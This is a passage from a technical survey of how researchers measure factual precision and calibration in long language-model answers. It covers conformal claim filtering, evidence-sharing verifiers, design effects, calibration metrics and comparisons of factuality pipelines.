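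To set the threshold, people label the claims in n responses as correct or incorrect. For each response, let r be the lowest threshold that removes all of its incorrect claims. If α is the error rate that the user will accept, the program sorts the values of r from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 49 labeled responses and an α of 10%, k is 45. A new response has its own unknown r, which is equally likely to fall in any of 50 positions relative to the 49 known values. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 45th, in which case the threshold removes every incorrect claim. If no two values of r are equal, the general guarantee is

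$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{every remaining claim is correct}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The main assumption is exchangeability, which roughly means that the labeled responses and the new one come from the same source, in no particular order. A threshold set on biographies therefore carries no guarantee for medical answers. The labels must also be correct, but the claims within a response don't have to be independent, because each response contributes only one value of r. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate either, although bad scores cause the program to remove more true claims.

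The guarantee holds on average across responses, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular answer is correct. An empty response counts as correct because it contains no incorrect claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto labeled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For biographies, filtering raised the share of fully correct responses from about 25% to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. In one biography, the filter removed a journalist's date of birth and award nominations but kept his profession and newspaper. For questions people typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 points, and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. For math problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only a tenth of the claims.

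Their labels treated subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as incorrect. An opinion could therefore stay in a "fully correct" answer.

### Keeping claims together with their premises

This filter can remove a premise and keep the claims that rest on it. In an example from *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025), a solution to a math problem expresses the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the two expressions equal. The filter removed one expression but kept the step that set "these" equal. Every remaining step was true, but a reader could no longer follow the argument.

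They call a response coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. GPT-4o draws a graph with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it. The filter first removes claims with a high risk score, then removes any claim that depends directly or indirectly on a removed one. In the bridge answer, removing the year 1922 would also remove the four false claims derived from it and leave the five true ones.

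Calibration works as before, except that the remaining claims must now be coherently factual as a set. The lower bound of 1 − α doesn't depend on the quality of the graphs, as long as the labels are right. The upper bound requires the graphs to capture the real dependencies and assumes that every original response contains an error.

On competition math problems, when the filter kept close to 80% of the claims, about 90% of the filtered responses were coherently factual. When it kept nearly 90% of the claims, 85% of the responses were. These are good results, but only 28% of the original responses contained an error. Reaching 90% meant fixing about two-thirds of those.

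A coherent response can also fail to answer the question. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free responses contained a correct final answer, the same share as with Mohri and Hashimoto's filter. But the coherent responses were more useful as drafts. When GPT completed them, its error rate fell from 28% to about 11%, compared with about 17% when it completed drafts from the simpler filter.

False claims also often depend on one another. Half of the graphs with any false claims had an arrow between two false claims. For biographies, however, GPT-4o produced nonsensical graphs, some of which contained cycles. A person's birthplace and list of films don't follow from each other, so such a graph usually has little to capture. Coherent factuality is likely to be more useful for explanations and arguments than for the biographies on which researchers developed FActScore.

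### What strict targets cost

*Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng, 2026) reports that the coherent filter can remove nearly 60% of the true claims at targets above 90%. In one case, a model correctly solved a problem in 12 steps using Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The model rarely chose this method, so key steps were missing from its other solutions and had a confidence score of zero, and the filter removed all 12 steps.

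Hittesdorf and colleagues trained a better scoring model on up to 30 features, including how often a claim recurs, where it appears and how well it is connected in the graph. Ordinary training doesn't work with the filter's yes-or-no decisions, so they replaced these with smooth approximations during training. They restored the original filter for the final test, which preserves the guarantee. With the new scores, the filter kept 9 of the 12 steps.

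At a 97% target on math problems, the method kept an average of 1.76 claims per solution, up from 0.73. The average solution had 7.3 claims, so the method still removed about three-quarters of them. At targets of 98% and 99%, it removed every claim.

*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the threshold while the model is still writing. A learned uncertainty score rises as the solution grows, and the program stops when the score crosses the threshold. The user can choose a "no-false" guarantee, that the response contains no false claims, or a "no-miss" guarantee, that it contains all the true claims in the full solution, possibly along with some false ones.

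With a 90% target, the no-false version kept 25% to 35% of the claims, depending on the dataset. This isn't directly comparable with the 80% for Rubin-Toles and colleagues because the targets mean different things. Wang and colleagues calibrate the no-false threshold only on responses that contain an error. If 28% of responses contained errors and the filter missed 10% of those, fewer than 3% of all responses would still contain one. The no-miss version removed only 4% to 10% of the claims and left, on average, about half a false claim per response.

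Strict targets can also remove every claim from a response. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers that two models wrote after up to three rounds of searching. With a 95% target, 96% to 97% of the responses had no unsupported claims, up from 56% to 76% without filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the responses empty.

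In the worst case, fewer than 10% of GPT-4o-mini's responses to one set of questions were non-empty, and only 72% of those were fully supported. The 95% target would badly mislead anyone who reads only the non-empty responses.

The small calibration sets partly explain this. Each had 30 responses, so k was 30 and the threshold was the highest of the 30 values of r. One false claim with a very high score was enough to make the filter remove almost everything. A larger set would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't make a confidence score better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. Evaluators should therefore report the share of claims kept and the share of empty responses alongside any such guarantee.

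### Sharing evidence between claims

If several claims depend on the same fact, evidence about one can help check the others. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) combines evidence in a graphical model, a network that represents how the probabilities of different statements affect each other. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each retrieved passage with 0.99. A language model then judges whether a passage entails or contradicts a claim, and how likely that relationship is.

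In one example, a passage entails the claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages were certainly true, the odds in favor of the claim would be

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{4}{9}$$

This corresponds to a probability of 0.31, which rises to 0.32 because the passages are not quite certain. The program then finds a new passage that contradicts the unfavorable one. The unfavorable passage becomes less credible, so the claim's probability rises to 0.59 and its verdict changes to supported.

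Repeated evidence can distort these probabilities, just as repeated claims distort precision. If two copies of the same news report each entail a claim with probability 0.8, the claim's probability rises to about 0.94. The model can mark the copies as equivalent, but its published formulas still count both in full.

Marinescu and colleagues compared three versions of FactReasoner with other verifiers on 157 biographies with human labels. The table gives the results with Llama 3.1 70B, where F1 measures how well each method identified the supported claims.

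| Method | Evidence for each claim | F1 | Average error in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | Its own passages | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| VeriScore's prompt | Its own passages | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| FactReasoner 1 | Its own passages | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| FactReasoner 2 | All passages found for the response | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| FactReasoner 3 | All passages, with links between them | 0.83 | 0.11 |

The improvement came from letting each claim use the passages found for other claims. With only a claim's own passages, the graphical model did no better than FActScore's prompt. The prompts never received all the passages, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain would remain without the graphical model. Links between passages made no difference, mainly because most of them marked passages as equivalent. They might help on subjects where sources disagree.

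FactReasoner has no links between claims, so it doesn't represent that the bridge's anniversary follows from its opening year. But its second and third versions compare every passage with every claim, so a page that gives the year as 1932 could count against all five false claims. This takes a lot of computation. A response with 30 claims and three different passages for each would need 2,700 comparisons, and links between the passages would add about 8,000 more.

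Marinescu and colleagues also propose a score based on entropy, the average of −P log P over a response's claims, where P is a claim's probability of being true. They interpret a value near zero as a sign that the response is truthful. But −P log P also approaches zero as P does, so a response whose claims are all certainly false gets the same score of zero as one whose claims are all certainly true.

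Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use FactReasoner's graph to correct responses. Their system gives a language model all the false and unverified claims together, along with every passage linked to the false ones, and the model rewrites the response. An earlier method, RAC, corrected each claim using only that claim's own documents, so it could fix the bridge's opening year but leave the anniversary wrong. However, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also use FactReasoner to measure the improvement in precision, so a mistake in its verdicts could affect both the correction and the score.

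### How much information the claims carry

Dependence between claims also makes benchmark results less certain than they seem. Suppose an evaluator checks 500 responses with 30 claims each and finds a precision of 80%. If all 15,000 verdicts were independent, the standard error would be about 0.33 percentage points. But claims in the same response share a subject and sometimes a premise, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

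Let m be the number of claims in a response, ρ the average correlation between the verdicts on two of them, and σ² the variance of a single verdict. The variance of their sum is

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the correlation makes the variance. With 30 claims per response and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 15,000 claims therefore carry as much information as about 2,200 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.85 points.

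| Correlation within a response | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15,000 |
| 0.05 | 2.45 | about 6,100 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | about 2,200 |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | about 970 |
| 1 | 30 | 500 |

Correlation between claims can change the conclusion of a model comparison. If another model scores 82% on a benchmark of the same size, the difference is 4.4 standard errors if the claims are independent, but only 1.7 with a correlation of 0.2. A difference of 4.4 standard errors would be strong evidence that one model is better, while a difference of 1.7 could easily be due to chance. If both models answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt may recover some of the lost precision.

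In the bridge answer, a shared premise creates this correlation. If the four derived claims are true exactly when the opening year is true, and the other claims are independent, 10 of the 45 pairs of claims are perfectly correlated. The average correlation is then 0.22 and the design effect is 3, so the ten claims carry as much information as about 3.3 independent ones. This is fewer than the answer's six separate facts because one fact has five times the weight of each of the others.

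Evaluators can estimate the correlation between claims in the same response from how much precision varies between responses. With 30 claims per response and an overall precision of 80%, the standard deviation would be about 7 points if the claims were independent and about 19 if their correlation were 0.2. It is simpler to calculate one score per response and base the standard error on those 500 scores, which accounts for any dependence within a response.

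Longer responses add little information when their claims are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, a response with 30 claims is equivalent to about 4.4 independent claims, one with 60 is equivalent to 4.7, and no response can exceed 5. An evaluator who can collect twice as many verdicts should therefore add prompts instead of asking for longer answers.

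## Measuring calibration in long text

A reader who knows that a text's factual precision is 80% still can't tell which fifth of the claims to doubt. Hedges and stated probabilities can help, but only if the claims a writer presents as doubtful are false more often than the rest. Calibration is a property of a set of claims and can't be checked on a single one, because a claim with "probably" in it still turns out either true or false.

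### Two scores for a set of claims

Let $c_i$ be the confidence that a text or model attaches to claim i, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The claims are calibrated if, at every level of confidence β,

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = \beta) = \beta$$

For example, 70% of the claims with a confidence of 0.7 should be true. Exact values rarely repeat often enough to check this, so evaluators sort the n claims into M bins, such as all those between 0.6 and 0.7. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of claims in each bin $B_j$:

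$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

If a model gives 50 claims a confidence of 0.9 and 40 of them are true, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.1. If it gives another 50 claims a confidence of 0.6 and 30 are true, the gap is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) for all 100 claims is 0.05.

A low ECE doesn't mean that the confidence is useful. As Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, point out, a model whose confidences all equal its average accuracy has a perfect ECE, but nobody could use them to find its errors. The average Brier score detects this problem. Group the claims by stated confidence, with $n_k$ claims at level $c_k$, of which a share $a_k$ are true, and let ā be the share of all claims that are true. Then

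$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \bar a(1-\bar a)$$

Discrimination is large when true claims are concentrated at some confidence levels and false claims at others. In the table, three models make the same 100 claims, of which 70 are true. The two models that vary their confidence split the claims into a group of 60, of which 54 are true, and a group of 40, of which 16 are true.

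| Stated confidence | ECE | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 for the 60, 0.4 for the 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 for the 60, 0.5 for the 40 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

ECE ranks the model that gives every claim a confidence of 0.7 above the slightly overconfident one, although the overconfident model is much more informative. The Brier score reverses that order. Researchers also measure discrimination with AUROC (the same metric as the AUC in the MontageLie tests), which here is the chance that a true claim has a higher confidence than a false one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the constant-confidence model and 0.79 for the other two.

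ECE is also unreliable for small sets of claims. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten independent claims, each with a confidence of 0.5, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin will average about 12 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 claims, the average gap would be about one point, though it would be larger if claims from the same response were correlated.

If an extractor removes every hedge, every claim has a confidence of 1 and falls in the same bin. ECE and the Brier score then both equal 1 − P, where P is factual precision, so neither provides any information beyond precision.

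### Where the confidence comes from

An evaluator can infer the model's confidence in a claim from the wording of the text, ask the model for a number, or sample more answers and count how many agree with the claim. Readers normally see only the wording. A model that states every claim without hedging can still be well calibrated according to its repeated samples.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares ways of asking and sampling on seven open models and three question sets. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2-7B.

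| Source of confidence | Biographies, ECE | Biographies, AUROC | LongFact, ECE | LongFact, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's rating from 0 to 10 | 0.415 | 0.64 | 0.035 | 0.63 |
| Probability the model gives to "True" | 0.293 | 0.76 | 0.161 | 0.75 |
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.109 | 0.84 | 0.063 | 0.82 |
| Same share, ignoring samples that don't mention it | 0.417 | 0.66 | 0.116 | 0.63 |

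The ratings appear very poorly calibrated on biographies and very well calibrated on LongFact, but they were no better at separating true claims from false ones on LongFact. They probably appear well calibrated there because most LongFact claims are true, so a model that rates nearly everything highly comes close to the right average. The Brier scores on LongFact support this explanation, since sample agreement had a higher ECE than the ratings but a lower (better) Brier score, 0.099 compared with 0.117.

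Sample agreement depends heavily on how an evaluator treats samples that don't mention the claim. Suppose an answer mentions that the bridge carried trams, two of ten further samples also mention it, and the other eight leave trams out. The confidence is 0.2 if only support counts, and 1.0 if the evaluator ignores the eight samples that leave trams out. It is also 1.0 under the method of Liu and Cohan, who count only contradictions. The choice of method makes little difference for short answers, where every sample has to address the question. In long answers, samples often cover different details, so a low score may mean only that the fact was minor.

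Asking for ratings and measuring sample agreement seem to detect different errors. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, combining the two with a weight that depends on how much they disagree reduced ECE to 0.04, from 0.10 with sampling alone. Larger models also gave better calibrated ratings. Llama's ECE for ratings on biographies fell from 0.27 at 8 billion parameters to 0.11 at 70 billion, while its ECE for sample agreement stayed at 0.10.

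*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* also reports that models look better calibrated when the evaluator compares a response's average confidence with its share of true claims. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, with confidence measured by sample agreement, ECE was 0.056 per response and 0.100 per claim. Averaging can hide errors because overconfidence about some claims cancels underconfidence about others. The Brier scores differed far more, at 0.033 and 0.178, but averaging produces much of that gap even when there are no calibration errors to hide. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model makes 25 independent claims in a response, each with a confidence of 0.7, the expected Brier score is 0.21 per claim and 0.0084 per response.

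### How far one hedge reaches

Splitting a sentence can make a calibrated text look miscalibrated, even with the right probability for each hedge. Suppose "probably" in "The bridge probably opened in 1931 and carried trams" means 0.70 and covers the whole sentence. If the two parts are independent and each is true 84% of the time in sentences like this one, both are true about 70% of the time, so the writer's confidence is right. But if each part is scored separately at 0.70, the writer looks underconfident.

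An extractor that copies the hedge returns "The bridge probably opened in 1931" and "The bridge probably carried trams", each with a confidence of 0.70. But each is true 84% of the time, so the writer now looks underconfident by 14 points. The more parts a hedge covers, the larger this error becomes:

| Independent parts under one "probably" (0.70) | How often each part is true | Apparent underconfidence |
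|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0 points |
| 2 | 84% | 14 points |
| 3 | 89% | 19 points |
| 5 | 93% | 23 points |

The error always goes in this direction because a combined claim can't be more probable than any of its parts. The size of the error depends on how the parts are related. If the two claims about the bridge were always true or false together, each would be true 70% of the time, and copying the hedge would cause no error.

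The Brier score does not avoid this problem. Splitting the two-part sentence improves the average Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.15 because smaller claims are true more often, so average Brier scores from different extractors are not comparable, even for the same text.

Splitting can also hide overconfidence. Suppose the writer is 70% confident in the whole sentence, but its two parts are independent and each is true 70% of the time. The whole sentence is then true 49% of the time, so the writer is overconfident by 21 points. After splitting, each part is assigned 70% confidence, which matches its accuracy.

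When a sentence joins alternatives with "or", copying its hedge to each one gives impossible probabilities. If "He was probably born in Ireland or Scotland" becomes two claims with a probability of 0.70 each, the probabilities add up to 1.4, although he can't have been born in both places.

Merging hedged claims can leave an evaluator without a known probability to score. Suppose a text says "The bridge probably opened in 1931. It probably carried trams." Each claim has a probability of 0.70, and an extractor merges them under a single "probably". The probability that both are true is 0.49 if the claims are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70 depending on how they are related. The evaluator can't recover this joint probability from the hedges.

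This problem disappears if the evaluator gives partial credit. The expected share of true parts is 0.70 regardless of how the two claims are related. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to put a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and a fact-checking model grades the sentence's correctness on the same scale. A model maximizes its expected reward in training by stating the expected grade. But a reader who sees a 5 can't tell whether the sentence is certainly half right or has a 50% chance of being entirely right.

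It is often unclear which words a hedge covers. *MetaFaith* gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", where "possibly" applies only to the year. An extractor that copied it to every claim in the sentence would make the writer seem unsure that Obama is a politician. The language model that rates each claim's assertiveness can avoid this mistake because it is given the full response. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.68 on 800 texts of various lengths, which is useful, but the rating of any single claim could still be well off.

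Claims with numeric confidence can also be ambiguous. In a biography from Band and colleagues, a model gives a "50% likelihood" that the engineer Rory Byrne designed cars for "teams like Williams, Benetton, and Lotus". The 50% could apply to all three teams, at least one of them, or similar teams in general. If it applies to all three, and the parts are independent and equally likely, each should have a probability of about 79%.

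It is probably best to measure calibration on whatever the hedge covers, even if the evaluator measures precision on smaller claims. The evaluator then scores a joint hedge against the whole statement and scores separately hedged claims one by one. If a hedge could be read either way, the evaluator can compute the score under both readings and report the difference.

### Sentences and claims compared

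Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, measured how much the choice of unit matters in practice. They describe uncertainty methods by three design choices: how to decompose the response (into sentences or claims), how to score each unit, and how to aggregate the scores into one for the response. Most of the methods they tested score a unit by its consistency with repeated samples, and they fall into four families:

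- **Unit-response** methods check whether each further sample, taken whole, supports the unit.
- **Matched-unit** methods split the samples too, and compare the unit with the most similar one in each sample.
- **Question-based** methods turn the unit into a question, ask the model several times, and compare the answers.
- **Graph-based** methods link every distinct claim to the samples that support it, and score a claim by how central it is in the network.

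Five models from 2024 and 2025 answered 500 biography prompts and 400 new questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote one main answer and ten further samples per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the sentences and claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the results for biographies. "Stated" means the evaluator asked the model how likely the unit was to be correct. AUROC is for the best consistency method.

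| Model | Claims true | Sentences true | ECE, stated, claims | ECE, stated, sentences | AUROC, claims | AUROC, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 46% | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 46% | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 35% | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 53% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69% | 41% | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

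A sentence contained four or five claims on average, so it was true much less often than a single claim. The models don't seem to have allowed for this. For the two Gemini models and GPT-4o-mini, ECE rose by almost as much as accuracy fell, as one would expect if they gave a whole sentence about the same confidence as one claim in it. This is the merging problem again, but here the model makes the mistake instead of the extractor.

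Errors also seem to cluster within sentences. If errors in Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims were independent, only about 20% of its sentences would be entirely true, but the grader accepted 46%. Part of the difference may come from the grader overlooking wrong details in long sentences. The claim and sentence averages also cover slightly different material, because Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims but kept all sentences.

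Claim-level scoring had the higher AUROC for every model on both sets of questions, but claims aren't necessarily the better unit for a reader. Agreement among samples is a weaker signal for sentences, because a sample can support a true sentence only if it repeats all of its details. The sentence labels are also noisier. When GPT-4o regraded a subset of the units, its kappa with Gemini was 0.78 to 0.84 for claims and 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences.

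Units can also be too small to turn easily into useful questions. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the question "What was her profession?" has several correct answers (she is also a comedian and a writer), and "Was she an actor?" contains the answer. This is why question-based methods did better with whole sentences in most cases.

The simplest claim-level method, checking whether each sample supports the claim, had an AUROC within 0.01 of the best in every case. Its ECE was 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on the other questions. The graph-based methods ranked claims about as well but needed three times as many comparisons, and some gave scores that are useless as probabilities. PageRank, for example, had an AUROC of 0.77 but an ECE of 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. PageRank splits a total among all the nodes in the graph, so every claim scores near zero and the ECE nearly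 equals the share of true claims. An evaluator with labeled data could convert such scores into sensible probabilities without changing their order.

The plain average of the claim scores worked best overall as a single score per response. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlation with factuality by 0.10 to 0.17, since one doubtful claim is weak evidence about the rest. However, the average did not transfer well across question types. With the support check, its correlation with factuality was 0.56 to 0.73 on biographies but 0.09 to 0.50 on the science and geography questions.

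Bouchard and colleagues also used the scores to remove doubtful claims. Dropping the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. They warn that the shorter answer also sounds more confident, because readers aren't told that doubtful claims were removed.

### Asking what a reader would believe

Band and colleagues test readers' beliefs, so they don't have to choose a unit. A reader asks a model for a text, then uses it to give a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. For example, when a doctor gives an answer a 60% probability after reading a model's case notes, that answer should be correct in 60% of such cases.

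This handles the sentence about trams without a rule for copying hedges. The evaluator can ask when the bridge opened, whether it carried trams, or whether both statements are true, and the reader makes a separate forecast for each question. If the reader takes "probably" to cover only the date, the forecasts will reflect that interpretation.

To train Llama 2 7B in this way, Band and colleagues first sampled many paragraphs on the same subject and had another model summarize them, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Llama learned to write similar summaries. It then practiced with a simulated reader, and its reward was

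$$\log f(x, z)_y$$

the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. It also rewards naming plausible alternatives, since a reader who gives the correct answer no chance produces an unlimited penalty.

The trained model had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than versions of Llama trained only for factuality, with similar or better accuracy. Human readers gave similar results to simulated ones, and calibration also improved on science and biomedical questions not used in training.

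But evaluators using this test still have to choose which units to score, because they choose the questions. Band and colleagues wrote each prompt from an existing quiz question, then tested the text on that same question, so hedges on other facts in the paragraph didn't affect the result. Biographies have no single question, so for those they went back to splitting the text into claims. A language model estimated each claim's confidence from its wording, using a 1990 study of how people interpret phrases that express confidence.

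The result also depends on the reader. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, which isolates the effect of the text, but real readers bring their own knowledge and interpret hedges differently. A text that says nothing useful could also leave a cautious reader perfectly calibrated, so evaluations have to report accuracy alongside ECE here too.

In *LoVeC*, Zhang and colleagues have the model write a numerical confidence after each sentence. These numbers are easier to score than the wording of a paragraph, and the model produces them without repeated sampling. The paper reports better calibration than sampling methods at about 20 times the speed. It also tests models on a fixed text, where each model only assigns the confidences. This makes comparisons fairer, because a model that writes its own text can choose easier facts.

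However, their confidence reward gives the maximum to a certainly false sentence if the model marks it 0, just as it does to a true sentence if the model marks it 10. A page of obvious falsehoods, all labeled as such, would be perfectly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues add a reward for informativeness, and an evaluator can guard against this problem by reporting precision next to calibration.

### Being vague instead of hedging

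A writer who is unsure that someone was born on May 8, 1994 can write "probably" or just "in 1994". Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, automate the second approach. Llama 3 8B answers a question 100 times, and the program groups answers with the same meaning. It starts from the most common answer and adds similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. GPT-4o then writes a statement that fits every answer in the set. A larger share makes the statement vaguer and more likely to be true. The method uses labeled questions to find how large the share must be to reach a target accuracy, much as in conformal filtering. Accuracy on new questions met the targets.

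The resulting claims contain no hedge for an extractor to lose, and nobody has to decide what "probably" means or which part of the text it covers. However, factual precision rewards this kind of vagueness without limit. At a high confidence setting, the rewriting model that Jiang and colleagues trained turned the date of birth into "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". That claim will hardly ever be counted as false, but it contains almost no information. Band and colleagues may have seen a milder version of this effect, since they suggest that their model's biographies became more accurate partly because it made less precise claims.

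An evaluator who wants to compare hedging with vagueness needs to measure how specific each claim is. Otherwise, "in the 1990s" will always score higher than "probably in 1994", even when the guess is more useful to the reader.

### Matching the model's own confidence

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* uses the term "faithful uncertainty" for the match between a model's wording and its internal confidence. A model can have this without being calibrated, and vice versa, though the two are easy to confuse. The table shows three groups of claims, and 70% of the claims in each group are true.

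| Confidence in the wording | Agreement between samples | Share true | Gap between wording and samples | Gap between wording and truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

A model that flatly states the same wrong year for the bridge every time belongs in the top row.

For any such group, let e be the confidence in the wording, m the internal confidence and t the share of claims that are true. Then

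$$|e - t| \le |e - m| + |m - t|$$

Better wording can therefore remove only part of the error, because text that exactly matches the model's internal confidence is only as well calibrated as that confidence. For the models that Bouchard and colleagues tested, the ECE with the support check would still be at least 0.10 unless someone recalibrated the scores first.

The two goals can also conflict in training. *MetaFaith* reports that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can worsen the match with internal confidence. This makes sense for a model that is internally overconfident, since training it to write "probably" moves it from the top row of the table to the middle one. *MetaFaith* instead uses prompts that ask the model to reflect on its confidence before answering, which improved the match with internal confidence by up to 61%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their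 Uncertainty* trains a model to add hedges that reflect its internal uncertainty. This method needs no correctness labels and leaves accuracy essentially unchanged.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) measures both properties separately. It also treats the confidence a hedge expresses as a distribution instead of a single number, which allows for readers who interpret "probably" differently. The method rewrites an answer after the model produces it, so the result can be no better than the confidence estimate it starts from. The most reliable estimate in its tests again required repeated sampling.

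For a reader deciding what to believe, calibration against the world matters more than a match with the model's internal confidence. That match mainly helps developers find the cause of overconfidence. If the samples disagree but the text sounds certain, the wording is at fault. If the samples agree on a false claim, the model needs better knowledge or a search engine, and new hedges alone won't fix the problem.

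Combining subjects can hide both overconfidence and underconfidence. For 8 of the 13 models that Liu and Cohan tested, the internal confidence behind a given hedge tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations of 0.6 or more. Suppose claims marked "probably" are 90% true in geography and 50% true in medicine. In a benchmark that pools equal numbers of both, the word would appear perfectly calibrated at 0.70, but readers of the medical answers would trust it far too much.

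## How the scoring rules change which model looks better

Suppose two models answer the same questions. Model A makes 20 unhedged claims, of which 16 are true. Model B makes 10 unhedged claims, of which 9 are true, and another 10 marked with "probably", of which 6 are true. Even if the extractor finds every claim and the verifier makes no mistakes, either model can score higher, depending on the scoring rules.

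| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, hedges removed | 16/20 = 80% | 15/20 = 75% | A |
| Precision, hedged claims dropped | 16/20 = 80% | 9/10 = 90% | B |
| Precision, hedged claims checked as possibilities | 16/20 = 80% | 19/20 = 95% | B |
| F1@20, hedged claims dropped | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Brier score, "probably" read as 0.7 (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.175 | B |

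The rules suit different purposes. Removing hedges makes sense for someone who copies facts into a database, where the hedges would be lost anyway. Dropping hedged claims measures how far a reader can trust what a model states outright. Checking possibilities tests only whether a model avoids guesses that the evidence rules out. Few readers would want this rule, since it gives B full credit for four false guesses. F1@20 suits readers who want about 20 reliable facts, and those who adjust their confidence to the wording can use the Brier score.

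The Brier result doesn't depend much on the exact value of "probably". A gets a penalty of 1 for each of its four false claims, for a score of 4/20. B gets a penalty of 1 for its false flat claim, 0.09 for each true hedged claim and 0.49 for each false one, for a score of 3.5/20. B leads for any reading of "probably" between 0.36 and 0.84.

The F1 result is more fragile. With K set to 10 instead of 20, B leads by 0.90 to 0.89. An evaluator who uses the median claim count as K could therefore reverse the result by adding a few models that write short answers.

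### Six scores for the same answers

Real pipelines also give identical text different scores. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected 400 answers from four models to questions from five benchmarks. They scored the answers with their own pipeline, FaStfact, and four others, using the same language model for extraction and verification throughout. Annotators corrected the claims and verdicts to produce the reference score.

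| Source of the score | Score | Average difference from the reference claim count |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 0.792 | |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 3.4 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 7.3 |
| ExpertQA's method (FActScore with Google Search) | 0.919 | 21.3 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 14.3 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 9.1 |

The reference had about 18 claims per answer, and ExpertQA's method was off by more than that. The score is a version of F1, and an F1 of 0.987 requires precision of at least 97%, so FacTool must have accepted nearly every claim it extracted. SAFE's precision must have been at least 92%.

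Repeated and trivial claims almost always pass, which probably explains part of SAFE's high score. Wan and colleagues inspected the 57 claims SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer about types of knowledge and found fault with 39. Several were versions of the same point, that a priori knowledge rests on reason or logic, and another was that "2+2=4" is a mathematical truth.

The pipelines also give their verifiers different evidence. VeriScore, SAFE and FacTool use the short snippets in search results, which averaged 24 words. FaStfact's extractor first judges the claims it is confident about. For the rest, FaStfact downloads full web pages, which averaged about 7,000 words, and selects relevant passages.

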